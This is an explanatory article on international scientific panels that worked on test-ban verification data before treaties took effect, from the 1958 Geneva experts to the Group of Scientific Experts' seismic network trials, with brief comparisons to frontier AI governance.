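# International scientific panels with access to data before an arms control treaty is in force

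## What an interim scientific panel is

An interim scientific panel is an international group of scientists that works on agreed data about an activity before a treaty restricting that activity takes effect. The states concerned may still be negotiating the treaty, or they may have already signed it. The longest-running example is a group of scientists, most of them seismologists, who met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996 to work out how an international network could detect underground nuclear explosions. For much of that time, governments were far from agreeing on a treaty. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is now in a comparable position, since no arms control treaty covers it.

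States keep making decisions about weapons before a treaty enters into force. Russia, for example, observes a voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests that the Soviet Union began in 1990. But President Putin said in November 2025 that Moscow would have to respond if the United States or another participant in the test ban treaty carried out a full-scale test, according to Interfax's *МИД отметил, что РФ продолжает соблюдать свой добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания*. Such restraint depends on each side's estimate of what the other is doing, and each needs information to make that estimate.

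### From negotiation to entry into force

The interim period is the time before an agreement binds its parties. It can last a long time, as it has for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans nuclear explosions of every size.

Governments negotiated the text from 1994 to 1996 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *CTBT At Fourteen*, 2010). The talks took place at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva that decides by consensus. The conference failed to reach consensus in August 1996, so supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September.

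The treaty then opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and 71 states signed that day, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). (The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, legally exists so far only as a Preparatory Commission.) Signing does not make a state a party, but under general treaty law it obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, gives signing more weight. He told Chernenko, in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, that every signatory has already undertaken not to test.

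Ratification is a state's formal consent to the treaty, often given after a vote in its parliament. Fiji was the first to ratify, on 10 October 1996. The United States signed, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. It still considers itself a participant and works in the Preparatory Commission.

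A treaty becomes legally binding on its parties when it enters into force, usually after a set number of states have ratified it. The CTBT enters into force 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it, so any one of them can hold up the treaty for everyone. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) explains that the drafters listed the states that had formally participated in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and also appeared in official lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2026) describes the article setting this condition as probably the most important after the ban itself.

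Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* reports that 188 states have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 have ratified it, including only 35 of the 44 whose ratification is required for it to enter into force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names the other nine: Russia; the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified; and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have done neither. In a 2025 declaration that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes, supporters of the treaty regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among these states. The treaty opened for signature thirty years ago, and it is still unclear when the interim period will end.

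States can agree to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, which lawyers call provisional application. The CTBT's signatories set up the Preparatory Commission in November 1996, and it already runs the treaty's sensor network provisionally.

### Monitoring, verification and the compliance judgement

Monitoring means collecting and processing observations of the regulated activity, by instruments or people. Verification uses monitoring and other information to judge whether a party keeps to a rule. The compliance judgement is the decision on whether a party has broken the rule, and states normally keep that decision for themselves. UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute and a London research centre, lists what states must then decide: whether an allegation is genuine or political, whether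 a breach is minor or substantial, and whether it was intentional. The handbook also notes that verification and compliance cannot always be clearly separated.

A dispute from early 2026 shows why the distinction is still worth keeping. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 6 February a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. China denies the accusation.

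The International Monitoring System (IMS), the worldwide sensor network specified in the CTBT, recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Floyd explained in a CTBTO statement (2026) that the network can identify events consistent with explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These two were far below that level, and the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. CSIS, a Washington think tank, then examined satellite images of the Chinese test site. Its *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reports no indicators of a test and describes the open evidence as inconclusive.

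A compliance judgement is even harder to reach, because the treaty does not yet bind China as a party and, as CSIS points out, governments have not agreed on what counts as a nuclear test.

CSIS adds that American intelligence agencies have many more sources than the public does. A state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence are called its national technical means. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (CTBTO, 2022) allows every party to use them within international law, but requires all data from the shared network, raw and processed, to go to all parties. A government can therefore base an accusation on its own satellite images without showing them to anyone, but if the evidence comes from a shared instrument, the accused state has the same data. According to the handbook, technically advanced states can be expected to keep their own means even where a shared system exists,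 because they want to check for themselves.

An on-site inspection, in which inspectors visit the place where a violation may have happened, might settle a case like this. Under the CTBT, states can request one only after the treaty enters into force.

### Four defining features

An interim panel has international membership, agreed access to data, a technical mandate and no enforcement power. One example that meets all four conditions is the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) in Geneva. This is the usual short name for the group, whose full title, given in a Conference on Disarmament progress report (1991), refers to international cooperation in detecting and identifying seismic events. Console's *The GSE Story* recounts that Sweden submitted working papers on the idea in March 1976, and that the negotiating body then meeting in Geneva set up the group on 22 July. The group held its forty-fifth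 formal session in August 1996, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement sur la quarante-cinquième session* (1996).

International membership means that scientists from rival states work on the same material. Governments appointed the GSE's members, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic observatory.

Agreed access means that states have consented in advance to what data the scientists receive. The consent may cover only a few instruments, or only the weeks of a trial, but the panel does not depend on leaks or public data.

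The GSE's technical mandate was to "specify the characteristics of an international monitoring system". VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) stresses that such expert groups have no mandate to negotiate a treaty. They report to the body that created them and therefore have no enforcement power. A panel can state what an instrument recorded and how sure it is of the interpretation, but it cannot find a state guilty, order an inspection or impose a penalty.

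These features mark the panel off from three more familiar bodies:

- A literature-review panel, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change or the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI, assesses existing research and needs no special access to data.
- A treaty inspectorate, such as the one that checks chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, uses rights of entry that a treaty in force gives it.
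- A national intelligence service collects without the other side's consent and answers to one government.

Some relevant cases do not fit the definition neatly. The CTBT's Preparatory Commission is a permanent organisation with about 340 staff, not a panel in the usual sense, but it provides the longest record of shared monitoring under a treaty that is not in force. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, a Soviet-American cap on the size of underground tests, had no international panel, but it is useful evidence that a rule can have an effect before it is binding. Ringdal (1987) credits the treaty, which was then unratified, with helping to reduce the yields of tests, though not their number.

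| Date | Case | State of the rule at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Conference of Experts in Geneva studies how to verify a nuclear test ban | No treaty |
| 1974–1990 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Signed, not in force |
| 1976–1996 | Group of Scientific Experts | No treaty; negotiations on the CTBT from 1994 |
| 1989 | Wyoming memorandum: United States and Soviet Union agree to exchange data on chemical weapons | Chemical Weapons Convention under negotiation |
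| Since 1996 | CTBT Preparatory Commission | Signed, not in force |
| Since 2025 | United Nations scientific panel on AI | No arms control treaty |

### Claimed services and standing doubts

Supporters claim that interim panels test methods, settle technical disputes and give warning of violations.

One reason to test methods early is that the CTBT requires its verification regime to be ready at entry into force, so somebody has to build and test the system beforehand. The GSE did much of this while the ban was still hypothetical. The abstract of *GSETT 3* (1994) describes plans for the group's third global technical test, an "operationally realistic" trial of rapid data collection for a potential treaty.

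Supporters of a standing panel can point to the dispute over monitoring underground nuclear tests, which took place without one. When experts met in Geneva in 1958, there had been only one underground test, so they had to estimate how well seismology could monitor such tests from almost no data. The partial test ban of 1963 did not cover underground tests, in part because governments thought seismologists could not monitor them well enough. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next thirty years, although by the late 1960s the methods had reached the standard that negotiators had wanted in 1963. Shared data might have ended the dispute sooner. It is harder to say whether it would have changed the decision, because doubts about seismology may have been a respectable reason for governments that wanted to keep testing. According to VERTIC, Ola Dahlman, the Swedish scientist who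 chaired the GSE, drew the more modest lesson that scientists can do the preparatory analysis before political talks start, even without a commitment to start them.

Before a treaty is in force, it does not bind states, so a "violation" can only mean conduct that the treaty would forbid or that a state has promised, by signature or moratorium, to avoid. Warning of such conduct is useful if it reaches other governments in time for them to respond. UNIDIR and VERTIC argue that even imperfect detection deters cheating, because a cheat can never be certain of going unnoticed. According to Floyd, the test ban network would already detect an explosion one-thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb anywhere on Earth.

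The first doubt about such panels is that they can delay a treaty. A study group is an easy response to a demand for a treaty, because a government can send seismologists to Geneva instead of negotiators. VERTIC credits the GSE with keeping the idea of a test ban alive when there was little or no political appetite for one. A sceptic could argue that governments used those same twenty years of study to avoid a decision. Choosing between these readings would require knowing whether any government was otherwise ready to sign and used the group's unfinished work as an excuse not to.

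The panel's science can also become politicised, because governments appoint the members, supply the data and receive the reports. An expert backed by a ministry can raise a technical objection for political reasons. In 2017, VERTIC held workshops in Vienna and Pretoria on a similar group for nuclear disarmament. Participants wanted an "apolitical body", but they also wanted states to have room to interpret its mandate "to suit their foreign policy goals", and these aims may be incompatible.

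A panel's access may also be too limited to be useful. The CTBT bans every nuclear explosion, but its monitoring network cannot be relied on to detect those below 500 tonnes. Floyd told Chernenko that the network's sensitivity should improve but that it will never register yields close to zero. Inspections might close the gap, but they cannot begin until the remaining nine required states ratify the treaty. A panel with access this limited may find nothing because it could not look in the right place. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that a state breaking the rules may use a verification system to claim a "clean bill of health". A panel that sees only what states agree to show it would be easier to use in this way than a full inspectorate.

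## Who sits on a panel and what it is asked

What a panel can find depends on its access to data, the question it has to answer, its members' loyalties and the procedure when they disagree. Supporters of expert panels hope that scientists will agree where diplomats cannot. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, expressed that hope in October 1958. He thought scientists of all countries could find a common language once an international problem had been put in scientific terms. Scientists had just done so in Geneva, but when many of them met there again fourteen months later, they agreed on almost nothing.

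### The Conference of Experts, 1958

The conference grew out of a dispute over when to settle controls. Since 1946 the United States had held that an arms control agreement was worthless without a working control system, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first and discuss controls afterwards. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out how to monitor a test ban, so that a political agreement could take effect soon after ratification. Khrushchev, who had dismissed such talks as a delaying tactic, accepted a month later.

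Governments chose the delegates. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an insider's account that the CIA declassified in 1993, describes a single Western team of Americans, Britons, French and Canadians. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations, though the last three only presented papers that the Soviets had apparently written. The United States chose members with different views on a test ban. The physicist Ernest Lawrence opposed one, Robert Bacher moderately favoured one, and James Fisk was the neutral chairman. Secretary of State Dulles told reporters that he did not expect them to need political guidance.

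The experts were asked which methods could detect violations of a possible agreement to suspend nuclear tests. The Soviet side spent the first two days trying to widen the question, and wanted the West to promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. The West refused. The Soviets asked for a day's delay, "obviously to obtain instructions" in Scoville's view, and then gave way. This narrow mandate let the experts describe a control system without judging whether one was desirable or how much undetected cheating a government could accept.

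Tests in the air or the ocean were easier to detect, because they give off sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground test can be detected at a distance only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. To tell the two apart, the experts relied on the "first motion" of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. The experts agreed that to rule out 90% of earthquakes, at least five stations had to get a clear reading of the first motion from any event.

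That requirement determined the size of the network. The Western delegates calculated that they needed about 650 control posts to detect explosions worldwide down to one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT). The Soviets proposed 100. The West then suggested designing for five kilotons, which lowered its own figure to 160–170 and raised the Soviet figure to 130. The Soviets accepted the Western figure shortly before the talks ended. Each post would have about 30 specialists, and 15 to 20 of the posts would be on Soviet soil.

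The experts expected this network to identify at least 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. It would also detect one-kiloton underground explosions, but could distinguish only a small percentage of them from earthquakes. Each year, 20 to 100 events of five kilotons or more would remain unidentified, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. The experts agreed on this range without settling which end was right; according to Console, 20 was the Soviet estimate and 100 the American one.

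Some of the agreement came from evidence. The Soviets had calculated how far away posts could hear an explosion in the air. Three Western scientists then worked overnight through more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the practical ranges were much shorter. The Soviets accepted a Western draft with minor changes. They also gradually came to accept that explosions were difficult to identify from seismic waves, after seeing records of the American Rainier test, the only underground explosion for which records were available. Scoville, in *Extract of a Letter from Dr. Scoville to Mr. Andry*, called the seismic dispute "a real scientific difference of opinion".

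The West wanted aircraft to collect radioactive debris, but the Soviets insisted for weeks that ground stations were enough. Scoville thought their technical case was unsound and attributed it to fear of spying. The Soviets eventually accepted the flights, with foreign observers on board. Scoville counts this as a political concession, along with their acceptance of posts on Soviet territory and the principle of inspection. The West also made a concession, on detecting explosions at very high altitude. The delegates argued about this for about ten hours one Saturday, and the Western chairman dropped his side's demands the following Monday. The final text gave some preference to satellites but recommended no method.

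The conference reported unanimously on 21 August that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, within the limits it had listed. Eisenhower offered to negotiate on the basis of the report, and diplomats met in Geneva on 31 October. The scientists had reached agreement at least in part because the Soviet government wanted a report badly enough to let its delegation make concessions.

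### Technical Working Group II, 1959

The figures were already in doubt when the diplomats met. That same month, the United States completed Hardtack II, a test series with seven underground explosions, five of which produced useful seismic signals. The signals were only about 60% as strong as the Rainier data had implied, and at long distances the first motion was harder to read. American seismologists concluded that what the experts had said about five-kiloton explosions applied more nearly to explosions of about 20 kilotons, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

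Fisk told the officials at that meeting, on 30 December 1958, that the network would still detect nearly as much as before. But its ability to identify what it detected had deteriorated, and every unidentified event was a candidate for inspection. The officials saw that they would need more inspections, better instruments, more posts, or a treaty that exempted small underground explosions.

A second problem was theoretical. Scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had calculated that a tester could greatly weaken the seismic signal from an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. If they were right, the network could miss explosions well above its nominal detection limit. How practical this was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and on what other traces the work would leave. Corden wrote in 2013 that the idea had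 had "very long legs" in the American debate.

For months Soviet diplomats refused to consider the new data. In November 1959 they agreed to Technical Working Group II, in which Soviet, American and British experts would review the question. According to a summary of the *Report of the Delegation of the United States* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1960), the agreed terms of reference concerned using instrument readings to select suspicious events for inspection. Each side also had instructions from home. The Americans were to update the 1958 estimates. The Soviet team was led by Yevgeny Fedorov, whose agenda excluded any such revision. He treated the experts' report as a binding legal document and dismissed the American findings as mere "views".

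The two sides then drew different conclusions from the same explosions. To know how many earthquakes could be mistaken for a test, seismologists have to convert the yield of an explosion, *Y* in kilotons, into a seismic magnitude, *M*. Carl Romney, a Defense Department seismologist, proposed

*M* = 3.65 + log *Y*.

The Soviets left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the magnitudes and arrived at

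*M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*.

The formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons and diverge below that. At one kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the American magnitude is 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. This difference of about half a magnitude matters because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. The experts of 1958 had assumed that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000, and the Soviets, in their final report, put it at 3,000.

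Much of the quarrel was about which readings to trust. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to discard every reading taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, and the readings from two Californian stations that had reported unusually low values. The statistician John Tukey replied that other statisticians would look at anyone who did this "in a very peculiar way". Neither man could appeal to a settled definition of magnitude, because seismologists were using three slightly different scales.

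Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. It is hard to know whether the Soviets believed their own arguments. Harold Brown, a weapons-laboratory physicist on the American delegation, claimed in a secret report, *Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone*, that they accepted the muffling theory in private and denied it in formal sessions. Brown was not a neutral witness, since he went on to recommend that the United States resume testing. Barth read the verbatim records and saw no sign that the Soviets thought their arguments indefensible, but such records would not contain a private admission. Hans Bethe's conduct is better evidence on the science, because he supported arms control and still presented the case for a theory that damaged the prospects of a test ban.

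The scientific evidence had always been ambiguous, so ambiguity alone cannot explain why agreement stopped. In 1958 the experts had no earlier report to revise. A year later their report was the technical basis of a treaty under negotiation, and any correction to it changed the number of foreigners who would enter the Soviet Union. The new measurements were also all American, and the Soviets could criticize them more easily than they could replace them with their own.

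### Three inspections or seven

After this, the American government became less willing to use expert groups. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that American policy-makers came to doubt whether scientists could act apolitically in such a setting. A later seismic research group embarrassed the Soviet government, whose diplomats had to retract positions that Soviet scientists had taken there, because the scientists had gone further than their government would allow.

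Research continued outside the negotiations. In 1962 the United States presented results from Vela, its programme for improving the detection of nuclear tests. It had earlier wanted 12 to 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, chosen from an estimated 60 to 100 unidentified events above magnitude 4.75. The Vela results lowered that estimate to between 10 and 15. The United States also dropped its demand for internationally staffed posts in the Soviet Union and offered to accept fewer inspections, though it still insisted on some.

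By early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a seismologist, as *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out. In August 1962 the Americans had estimated that 50 to 75 Soviet events of all sizes would remain unidentified each year. Seven inspections would cover between a tenth and a seventh of them, and three would cover about one in twenty. Seismologists can estimate how many events will go unidentified, but their data cannot show whether a one-in-ten chance of inspection would deter a cheat, or whether seven inspections would expose military secrets.

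The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise on five inspections might not have been enough. They turned to a partial ban, which Britain and the United States had proposed in a draft treaty in August 1962. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and needed no international control system because the Americans could detect most atmospheric tests from outside Soviet territory. The three governments signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963.

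Underground tests remained legal, and a united panel might not have changed that. Vela had cut the number of unidentified events above the old threshold by more than four-fifths, but governments still could not agree on the number of inspections, although their positions were four apart. Barth credits the Cuban missile crisis, rather than any technical finding, with moving both sides towards an agreement.

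### VEREX, 1992–1993

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no system for checking that they comply. In 1991 its parties created a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". Unlike the seismologists, VEREX had no data stream of its own.

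The group met four times in Geneva in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures. Some, such as declarations by governments, surveys of scientific publications and satellite images, could work from a distance. Others needed access to a site, for example to interview staff, check equipment or take samples. The experts asked how much information each measure would yield, whether it could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, how much it would cost, and whether it could expose commercial secrets.

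They reported by consensus in September 1993. They found that no single measure could settle whether a state was complying, but that several in combination could do more, and that the measures could help raise confidence to varying degrees. Their mandate did not include deciding which measures to adopt.

Governments with very different views could accept a finding like that. The seismologists of 1958 had given figures for the number of posts, the yield and the number of unidentified events, so later tests could prove them wrong. VEREX offered no comparable detection rate, partly because of its subject. As Daley notes, the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may hold valuable secrets unrelated to weapons.

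Supporters of verification used the report to secure negotiations on a binding protocol, and the negotiations began in 1995. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and confidential business information. The talks then collapsed, which Daley attributes to ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. In July 2025 VERTIC wrote in its bulletin *Trust & Verify* that the convention still had no agreed set of measures for monitoring compliance.

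Field data would probably not have saved the protocol, because measurements could not have resolved the argument over export controls. Trials at real plants might have narrowed the claim that inspections would both miss every violation and expose every secret, but governments can disagree about what data show, as they did in 1959.

### Delegates and independent scientists

Government delegates can bring data that only their government holds, as the Americans did with Rainier and Hardtack, and they can make concessions on its behalf. The Soviet delegation's acceptance of foreign staff at 15 or more posts mattered because Moscow had presumably approved it. The drawback is that a government can instruct its delegates, or disown them afterwards.

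Scientists who serve in a personal capacity, as members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI do, speak only for themselves. The idea came up in the test ban talks in 1962, when eight states that had just joined the negotiations suggested an international commission of scientists, perhaps all from nonaligned countries. The Western draft treaty kept the word "scientific" in the commission's title but gave the seats to states, which could send anyone they chose. Of the fifteen members, four would presumably come from the West, four from the East and seven from nonaligned states. Jacobson and Stein take this as a sign that the Western powers expected the commission's business to be political.

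In 1969, for example, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published an assessment made outside the negotiations by leading seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers. According to Console's summary, explosions of ten kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere, those between one and ten kilotons in most regions, and smaller ones only with difficulty, especially if muffled. The delegates of 1959 had failed to agree on questions of this kind.

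This comparison makes the independent scientists look somewhat better than they should, because they had ten more years of research to draw on and no inspection quota depended on their answer. Seismologists as a profession also had government ties, since the American Defense Department had increased its funding of their research more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. The independent scientists' report was also not binding on anyone. In 1973, after another expert meeting in Geneva, two Swedish researchers concluded that occasional gatherings would achieve nothing without a continuous group and a clear political mandate. The Group of Scientific Experts was formed three years later.

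### Consensus and recorded dissent

No participating government can easily disown a consensus report. The 1958 report led to formal negotiations within ten weeks. But delegates often reach consensus by leaving things out or wording them loosely, as they did with the range of 20 to 100 events. Scoville complained that the final record did not fully clarify the technical facts on one disputed point, whether a tester could shield an explosion's radio signal. A consensus text is also hard to correct, because any member who likes the old figures can refuse to reopen them, as Fedorov did for weeks.

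Technical Working Group II ended without common findings on the disputed questions, and each delegation stated its own conclusions. Its records are more informative than a compromise would have been, because they show which stations and which magnitude scale the two sides disagreed about. They were also useful to opponents of a complete ban. Brown told his superiors that the "disagreed conclusions" offered a public justification for insisting on a limited treaty and resuming tests.

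The 1959 record showed disagreement between delegations, so a government could not tell whether an individual scientist privately found the other side's argument stronger. Signed opinions from each member, with reasons and the data they relied on, would show this. If Russians and Americans were on both sides of a question, diplomats would have good reason to think the science was unsettled. A split that exactly followed nationality would warrant more suspicion, although one side might still be right.

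## Testing a monitoring network before there is a treaty

The Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), which met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996, tried out its ideas in three worldwide tests, whereas the experts of 1958 and 1959 had argued about a network that nobody had built. In the first test, stations sent short coded messages over a telex network. By the third, a single data centre was publishing a list of the world's seismic events almost every day. Much of the work took place while no government was negotiating a test ban, so the group is a good case for judging whether technical preparation helps bring about a treaty or becomes a substitute for one.

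### A narrow mandate and a unanimity rule

Console, an Italian member of the group, divides its mandate into three parts. The experts had to describe a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links that would carry the data, and the centres that would process it, including the centres' cost. The disarmament conference did not ask them whether a ban was desirable or how many inspections it would need.

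States outside the conference could also send experts. Norway was not a member, but its seismologist Frode Ringdal served as the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (2022), by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, gives the fullest inside account. It is sympathetic to the group, since two of the three authors served in it.

According to North and Stead, in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* (2000), the members of the Group of Scientific Experts had to agree unanimously on every report, procedure, data format and test. In their *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament* (1984), they made this easier by jointly endorsing only the main text and the appendices with technical instructions. Other appendices summarised national studies and gave only the views of the countries that produced them.

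Reaching unanimity also took time. The Group of Scientific Experts' *Progress Report to the Conference on Disarmament on the Twenty-First Session* (1986) records that members were still redrafting their account of a test that had ended fifteen months earlier. Five study groups, each with two leaders from different countries, compiled the national research. Canada and East Germany led the group on stations, West Germany and Czechoslovakia the group on routine data, and Norway and Bulgaria the group on waveforms.

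Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States held talks on a complete ban from 1977 to 1980. The group continued after the talks ended, partly because it did not need a new mandate. In 1986 it was still working under the one from August 1979, and the conference only had to approve its next session. VERTIC adds that the group's research agenda had no connection to the political negotiations, so the scientists still had work after the talks failed.

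Governments also wanted better seismology for their own purposes, so they could support the group's work without having decided to support a ban. In 1968 the United States had agreed to pay for a large seismic array in Norway (a set of seismometers whose signals scientists process together) because the geology there was good for recording Soviet tests.

### From ground motion to event bulletin

The group published its basic design in March 1978. It assumed a network of more than fifty existing or planned stations, whose data would pass through four stages:

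1. At the station, a seismometer recorded the motion of the ground. Each day an analyst read the record by eye and measured the signals in it.
2. A national data centre put the measurements into a standard format and sent them by telex over the network that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) runs for weather data.
3. An international data centre collected the messages from all countries and worked out which signals came from the same event. It then calculated where and when the event had happened and how strong it was.
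4. The international centre sent the resulting list of events, called a bulletin, back to the participating states.

The third stage was the hardest. A station typically detects ten or more signals a day, so a network of 75 would produce at least 750, and signals from different events often overlap. In 1984 the Group of Scientific Experts called automatic processing of these data one of the most complex problems in the system.

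Level I data are the measurements that analysts made at the stations, including each signal's arrival time, amplitude and dominant frequency. Level II data are mainly waveforms, the full record of how the ground moved, and are many orders of magnitude larger. Under the group's design, stations would send Level I data routinely and Level II data only on request, for events of particular interest. A government-authorised facility would have to make the request through an international centre.

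The difference matters politically because Level I data are already an interpretation. An analyst at the station has decided that a movement is a signal and where it begins. Foreign scientists need the waveform to check that reading or to look for a weak signal that the analyst missed or left out.

Ringdal and colleagues recall that the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to move in small steps, and that for many years Soviet experts did not attend technical workshops outside Geneva. These states had accepted Level II data on request in the group's unanimous reports, but they were warier of a system that relied on waveforms. Sending only their own readings presumably appealed to them partly because it gave them some control over what foreigners could learn from their stations.

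In July 1986, the year after Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet ambassador Victor Israelyan changed the Soviet position. He told the conference that, with digital recording and better communications, the system would be much more effective if the international centres also received and processed waveforms. The Group of Scientific Experts agreed in 1987 to test this and published a revised design in March 1989.

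Even then, countries sent only the segments of waveform around signals they had detected, so someone in the sending country still had to notice the signal first. Objections to sending continuous waveforms in real time lasted until after the second test, when, according to North and Stead, "rapid political changes" removed them.

Even if Moscow had agreed, the experts of 1978 could not have shared waveforms by telex on the scale of the 1991 exchange, which came to 3.1 megabytes a day. According to Console, telex in the 1970s carried 80 bits a second. At that speed, a line running day and night would transmit less than one megabyte a day.

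### Three worldwide tests

The basic figures for the tests, from Ringdal and colleagues, are as follows.

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | January 1995 to early 2000 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 by the end |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 133 by the end |
| Data | Level I only | Level I and segments of waveform | Continuous waveforms from the main stations, waveforms on request from the others |
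| International centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) | The same three and Canberra | Arlington |

The group first proposed a full-scale test in 1978 but did not hold one until 1984. In the meantime, members ran two smaller exchanges of readings, and the WMO authorised regular use of its network for seismic data from December 1983. Members knew before the test that most of the good stations were in the northern hemisphere, that standardisation was going slowly, and that nobody had much experience of sending data from Africa, Antarctica or South America.

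The first test showed that the weather network could carry the readings without distortion in many parts of the world, and that most of the group's procedures worked. The main shortcomings were in equipment and standardisation. These shortcomings, advances in digital recording and communications, and the Soviet change of mind all led to the redesign that the group published in 1989.

For the second test, countries had to extract waveforms and send them fast enough to be useful. A trial of the communication links in late 1990 had helped them sort out practical problems, according to the Group of Scientific Experts (1991). The stations then supplied data for 42 consecutive days (*Regional detection performance during GSETT-2*, 1991). IRIS, an American seismological consortium, holds a data set from the test that covers 3,000 events.

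Countries sent data both by email and over the telex-based weather network, and email worked better. The bigger lesson was how hard it was to combine the data centres' results. All four centres located events, and they took turns merging their lists into one. Two centres could assign the same signal to different earthquakes, and the centre on duty then had to choose between them. North and Stead describe the task as very complex.

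Having several centres was politically attractive because, with one in Moscow and another just outside Washington, neither superpower had to rely on the other's processing. But this arrangement caused so much work during the test that the group concluded the final system should have a single centre.

### Running the network every day

The third test put that conclusion into practice. The group divided the stations into primary stations, which sent waveforms continuously to the centre in Arlington, and auxiliary stations, which sent theirs on request so that the centre could locate an event more accurately. Small trials started in 1993, and full operation began on 1 January 1995.

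*Monitoring a CTBT* (Ringdal 1996) reports that recruiting countries was harder and slower than the organisers had expected. In August 1994 the plan was for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. A year into the test, 45 countries were providing data from 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations. Participation was voluntary and governments covered their own costs, though some helped others with money or equipment. The United States paid the largest share. The Arlington centre had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated 30 million dollars a year.

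Some failures appeared only because the system had to run every day. A magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Kuril Islands in October 1994 exposed a scaling problem in the software that grouped signals into events. In May 1995 the database broke down, and the centre published no bulletin for 8 to 14 May, the only gap in just over five years. Over those five years the bulletins listed 99,212 events, or about 53 a day.

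In March 1996 the centre replaced the grouping software with an extended version of a method that Ringdal and Kværna had developed in Norway. Older programs started from a trial location and searched for combinations of signals that fitted it. The new one covered the globe with a grid of 2,562 points. For each point, it counted the stations that had recorded a signal at about the time one would have arrived from an event there. If the count was high enough, the program declared an event.

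Analysts still had to check the software's results. By 2000, they were rejecting about half of the events it proposed, and they had added about a tenth of the events in the final bulletin themselves. In May 1996, two teams analysed the same data independently. Their bulletins differed mainly on events near the network's detection limit, which are also the events that would matter most if a state tried to hide a small explosion.

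A second experiment, in July, showed that much more data from auxiliary stations brought only minor improvements. By then the negotiators had settled the size of the treaty's seismic network.

Location accuracy remained a problem. The aim was to locate an event on land to within 1,000 square kilometres, a circle about 18 kilometres in radius. This is also the largest area the treaty allows for an on-site inspection, so a larger error could send inspectors to the wrong place. Ringdal (1996) reported that the network still needed considerable calibration. Station coverage in the first year had been uneven, and he based many of his conclusions on the regions where it was good. The network performed as theory had predicted in those regions, which gave him confidence in the estimates for other regions but did not test them.

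### What passed into the treaty

In December 1993, before the CTBT negotiations began, the members of the conference decided to take the group's work into account. The scientists presented their plans for the third test to the negotiators in March 1994. The negotiators realised they could save a good deal of money by adopting the idea of a single data centre and much of its processing system.

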